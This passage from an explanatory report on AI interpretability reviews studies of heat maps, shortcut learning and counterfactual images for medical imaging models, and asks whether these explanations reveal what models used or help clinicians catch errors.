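Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of training with less computing power.

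Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training models with and without the layer, across three orders of magnitude of computation. The layer made the models perform slightly worse, but this loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B is still far smaller than the leading models, so it is not yet known whether the pattern continues at their scale.

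The exact sum also covers only the last step. A large neural network still calculates how strongly each concept is present, and nobody can read that calculation the way they can read a rule list. If a lender used such a model, a concept labelled "financial risk" might respond to the name of a neighbourhood. The concept attribution would correctly show that "financial risk" raised the score for refusal, but an auditor would have to remove the neighbourhood from the application to find out why.

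## Medical images: whether heat maps show what the model used

A list of rules about single pixels would mean little to a doctor, so developers of medical image models usually supply a heat map instead. The doctor is meant to judge whether the bright area makes medical sense and trust the model's reading more or less accordingly.

### Two claims in one picture

Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the heat map is brightest over the lower left lung. This could mean that the pneumonia is there, which the doctor can check against the scan. It could also mean that the model relied on that area to reach its conclusion. Looking at the scan can't confirm this, because it is a claim about the model rather than the patient.

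Whether a heat map marks the disease and whether it shows what the model used are separate questions. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map may overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it, even if the model used something else. A map that highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray doesn't help locate the disease, but it may accurately show that a bad model relied on the label.

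Doctors usually also want to conclude that a sensible heat map means the model's reading is more likely to be right. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because a model can use the right part of a scan and still misclassify it.

### Covid-19 models that learned where an X-ray came from

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to find out what they learned. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single US hospital. A model could therefore separate the two groups using any consistent visible difference between the collections, even if it was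 unrelated to Covid-19. Researchers call reliance on such unrelated differences *shortcut learning*.

The models did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers for the left and right sides, which had a different style in each collection.

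To test what the maps suggested, DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used differences in how patients were positioned.

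The heat maps were useful here mainly as a source of hypotheses. The researchers could look through many maps, notice a pattern and edit the images to test it, but a doctor with one patient and one map can't do this.

Performance on outside data still dropped when DeGrave and colleagues trained models on more similar sources, with positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public data set, but none in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from the Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, so the drop they saw may have come from combining those images with negative ones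 from a different source.

### Can a heat map warn of a mistake?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most direct test of heat maps as a safeguard in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US government hospital. They then tested both models on 25,554 other X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the models judged whether each of up to twelve findings was present, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. Depending on the model and the hospital, between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the models flagged as present were wrong, so the test included many errors that heat maps could help catch.

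The first test was whether the maps pointed to the disease. For 520 findings at Stanford, radiologists had outlined the affected area, and other radiologists had marked the most representative point. The radiologists' points fell inside the outline 88.8 percent of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer. Results varied by finding. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's map located 96.4 percent of enlarged hearts, but in Hanoi it located only 5.3 percent of cases of thickened lung lining.

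To find out whether a map could warn of an error, Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that a hospital could calculate without knowing the correct diagnosis. They used *enrichment*:

E = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 60 percent of the image and contains 96 percent of the heat map's brightness, E is 96/60, or 1.6. An evenly bright map has an E of 1. For the convolutional network, the median E was about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags.

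The table shows how well enrichment and the model's confidence (the distance of its score from the threshold) separated correct flags from wrong ones. The first two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how this figure changed when Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to an error detector that used confidence and the model's consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image.

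| Model and hospital | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

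Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the study rules out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any of the sites.

Adding the map made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi because the relation between map concentration and errors had reversed. At the training hospital, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change for this network, but the transformer showed no reversal.

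Most of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Maps for an enlarged heart are usually more concentrated than maps for infiltration, a vague cloudiness in the lung. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of heart flags and 40 percent of infiltration flags are right at one hospital, but 60 and 20 percent at another. Concentrated maps will then be more common among errors at the first hospital and among correct flags at the second, even if the map doesn't help tell correct flags from errors within either finding. In the study, enrichment was close to guessing at telling them apart within individual findings, both at the training hospital and in Hanoi.

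The maps were somewhat more useful for detecting findings that the models had missed. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on labelled cases from Stanford, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. Enrichment had added almost nothing to the detector fitted at the training hospital.

Enrichment is a crude measure, since a map over the wrong lung scores as high as one over the lesion. Radiologists would look more closely, and the study didn't test how they would use the maps. But if a doctor at Stanford had applied a stricter rule and rejected every flag whose map peaked outside the diseased area, they would have rejected 31 percent of the convolutional network's correct flags and 85 percent of the transformer's, among findings with an outline.

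### The map as a rearrangement of the score

All these maps depended on what the models had learned. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced each model's final layer with random numbers, the new maps barely correlated with the old ones. The maps passed this randomisation test but still didn't reveal errors.

These results are compatible, because a faithful map of a wrong reading should highlight whatever led to the error. The study is strong evidence against using these maps to detect errors, but much weaker evidence that they are unfaithful.

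For some networks, the link between map and score is exact. The convolutional network in this study divides an X-ray into a grid of 100 cells, averages each detector's responses over the grid and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map M for such a network satisfies

Σ M = N × (y − b)

up to a constant scale. The sum runs over all N cells, y is the score for the finding, and b is a constant that the network adds for every patient. If y − b is 3, the cells must add up to 300. They could be ten cells of 30 and ninety of 0, or a hundred cells of 3. The two maps would look very different, but the score would be the same.

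Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map spatially rearranges evidence already in the score, so it isn't a second opinion on the score. A doctor who sees a high pneumonia score and a lung highlighted on the map may count them as two separate signs of pneumonia, although both come from the same calculation. The map could still have helped by showing where the evidence lies, which the score doesn't show. In this study the location added little, because the evidence for confident false alarms was also in the chest.

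### Heat maps from models that answer questions

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Software can turn its attention weights into a heat map. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested such maps in three ways:

1. They compared the map with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays, and with shifted and random boxes.
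2. They compared it with radiologists' more precise outlines in 643 cases.
3. They covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray with grey in turn, measured how much this weakened the model's answer, and checked whether the patches that mattered most were also the brightest on the map.

The first two tests check whether the map shows where the finding is, and the third checks whether the model relied on the bright areas. The models included Google's MedGemma, two fine-tuned versions of it, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, and LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model.

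On the first test, MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the true boxes (0.037) than with shifted boxes (0.042) or distant random ones (0.052). The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern, and LLaVA-RAD's attention overlapped even less with the true boxes. The table gives results for the other two tests.

| Model | Brightest point inside the outline | Correlation between attention and the effect of covering a patch |
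| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma, original | 7.2% | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | 21.0% | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 42.9% | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.2% | +0.137 |

Of the five maps, the fully fine-tuned MedGemma's was the best at pointing to the disease but the worst at showing which patches affected the answer. A radiologist choosing by eye would probably have preferred it.

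LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time. Covering any part of the X-ray therefore made almost no difference, so the correlation describes very small effects. The other models used the image, but their maps didn't show how. The negative correlations are weak, and MedGemma's were slightly positive on a second data set, so attention was probably nearly unrelated to which parts of the image mattered, rather than focused on the wrong places. Five other ways of making maps for MedGemma, including Integrated Gradients, did no better overall.

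Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the same protocol on two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps, to check that a good map would pass the tests. They state that the classifiers passed all three tests, but they report results only for the outlines and, for one classifier, an insertion test. On the outlines, both classifiers' maps did clearly better than shuffled versions on every measure. In the insertion test, the map did slightly better than a random order (0.690 against 0.666).

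The classifiers probably did better because their developers trained them specifically to recognise findings in X-rays, and because they aren't given a question from which they could guess the answer. Each Grad-CAM map is also specific to one finding, which was an advantage in the breast MRI study too. But the difference is less clear than the summary suggests. The paper emphasises that no vision-language model's map had more than 22 percent of its weight inside the outlines, yet the figure for one classifier was only 20.9 percent.

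A model can also use the right area when no heat map is available to show it. CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, doesn't expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the box a radiologist had drawn and compared the effect with covering a random box of the same size. Covering the radiologist's box had a far larger effect on one data set, but there was no clear difference on another.

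### What clinicians do with a misleading model

Even an accurate map helps only if doctors respond to it correctly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the AI was deliberately biased. Half the participants also received heat maps.

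The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, that are irrelevant to pneumonia, so clinicians had a fair chance to notice the bias.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

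| | Reading only | Reading and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have helped a little, but they almost certainly didn't offset the harm from the biased model. This failure differs from the one in the vision-language models because the maps showed the fault and many clinicians still followed the model. The University of Michigan quotes Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

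Other studies suggest that heat maps add less than the AI's reading does. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps. The additional gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant.

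Explanations can still affect trust. In an experiment described by Healthcare in Europe, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), the paper on the experiment, reports that physicians trusted the advice more readily when the explanation concerned the case at hand than when it concerned the AI's general method. This was true whether or not the advice was correct.

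Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct diagnosis because the heat map looks wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that a model classified correctly after eight readers had judged it benign. Seven of the eight thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often it happens. It shows why doctors need to know what a heat map is evidence of, because if this one didn't reliably show what the model had used, it wasn't a good reason to reject the model's diagnosis.

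*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found a similar pattern for explanations in general. They helped when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, but a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with wrong advice.

### Changing the scan until the reading changes

A heat map doesn't show what the model detected in the bright area, so researchers have also developed counterfactual explanations for scans. A *counterfactual image* is a version of the scan altered so that the model gives a different result. The doctor can compare the two to see what changed. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, requires the changes to be minimal, realistic and meaningful.

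Realism matters because a barely visible adversarial change can also flip the model's reading. Most methods therefore use a second model that has learned what real scans look like. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Newer methods often use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images.

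DeGrave and colleagues used the earlier technique on their Covid-19 data. To make a negative X-ray look positive, the generator made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect. But it also often added or removed side markers and changed the image's borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite reading, which suggests that the generator had changed most of what they used. A heat map could have shown that a marker mattered, but not which style of marker counted as a sign of Covid-19.

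Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains one black box with another. If the altered scan shows a convincing tumour, the tumour may reflect what the generator learned about tumours, while the classifier responded to something else in the picture. Their method uses no generator:

1. Take a scan that the classifier reads as healthy, and find the most similar scan that it reads as diseased.
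2. Find a smallest set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough for the classifier to call it diseased when the rest is covered.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan and move its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set.
4. Stop when the reading changes. If it doesn't change within a set limit, try a larger rectangle.

They tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, and report that their altered images stayed closer to the originals than images produced by generators did. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and the method showed how small a change to the image would have made the classifier report a tumour.

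The results don't have to look like disease, and Kelly and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to know if a medically meaningless smudge changes the classifier's answer from "healthy" to "diseased". This seems right for auditing, because a generator that allows only realistic changes could hide such a weakness. But a smudge is of little use to a doctor who wants to know what feature of the patient's scan would have led to a different reading.

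### Checking that an altered scan is realistic

Radiologists' ratings of how realistic edited scans look mean little unless they also rate real scans. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 mammograms from which a model had removed the lesion, mixed with 30 real healthy ones, without knowing which were which. Both kinds often received only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, so the low scores for the edited mammograms weren't clear evidence that the model had failed.

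Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used a wider set of checks. Their system adds a finding to a chest X-ray from a written instruction, without searching for a change that flips a classifier. They checked three things:

- *Realism.* Two radiologists found 93 percent of 800 altered X-rays realistic.
- *The intended change.* For six of the eight findings, the requested finding appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images. The rates for emphysema and lung nodules were only 76 and 70 percent, so the researchers dropped them.
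- *The same patient.* They compared each altered X-ray with the original, and used real follow-up X-rays of people who had developed the disease as a benchmark. Whether the altered or the real follow-up images were closer to the originals depended on which network measured the similarity.

They then gave altered X-rays to four existing models. Adding one finding, such as fluid in the lungs, changed the models' predictions for all the others, including hernia. The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, in which any sign of illness raises the score for every illness.

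But some of these changes may have been justified. When Cooke and colleagues asked for a different finding, an enlarged heart also appeared in at least 35 percent of the images, so a model that reported one was sometimes right. They also warn that the edits may contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to see. A realistic image therefore does not prove that the visible change caused the new reading.

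Another approach is to test altered images on other models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered images of tumour tissue and found that three independent classifiers changed their predictions in the intended direction. This makes it less likely that the alterations exploit a quirk of one model. But all three classifiers were trained on the same collection of tissue images, so they could rely on the same shortcut.

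Altered images can also help correct a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real and altered X-rays together, which reduced the apparent shortcuts and improved its accuracy on outside data for five of six findings. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) also reports using such images to detect and reduce shortcut learning.

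### Explanations, or validation and confidence?

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals, because testing a model at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. If more men than women have Covid-19 at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex from an X-ray will gain accuracy at both without detecting the disease. They showed that networks can recognise sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, across different data sets. A model's confidence wouldn't reveal a shortcut either, because the shortcut can make the model confident.

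Chapagai and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about models already in use. They recommend that hospitals monitor confidence and use their labelled cases to adjust thresholds, because a model that ranks patients well can still lead to poor decisions. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above most others. But with the threshold from the training hospital, it detected only 0.8 percent of these cases, compared with 42.4 percent where it was trained. A hospital could correct this by changing the threshold, but not by producing a heat map for each patient.

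The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different users. DeGrave and colleagues were investigating a model, and could look for patterns across many images and confirm them with edited ones. That is a good reason to require such an investigation before a hospital adopts a model, but not to put a heat map beside every reading, and the studies of clinicians give little support for doing so.

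Confidence is only a modest safeguard, though. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. In the more confident half of the flags, 42.1 percent were still wrong, compared with 50.3 percent in the half with the most concentrated heat maps.
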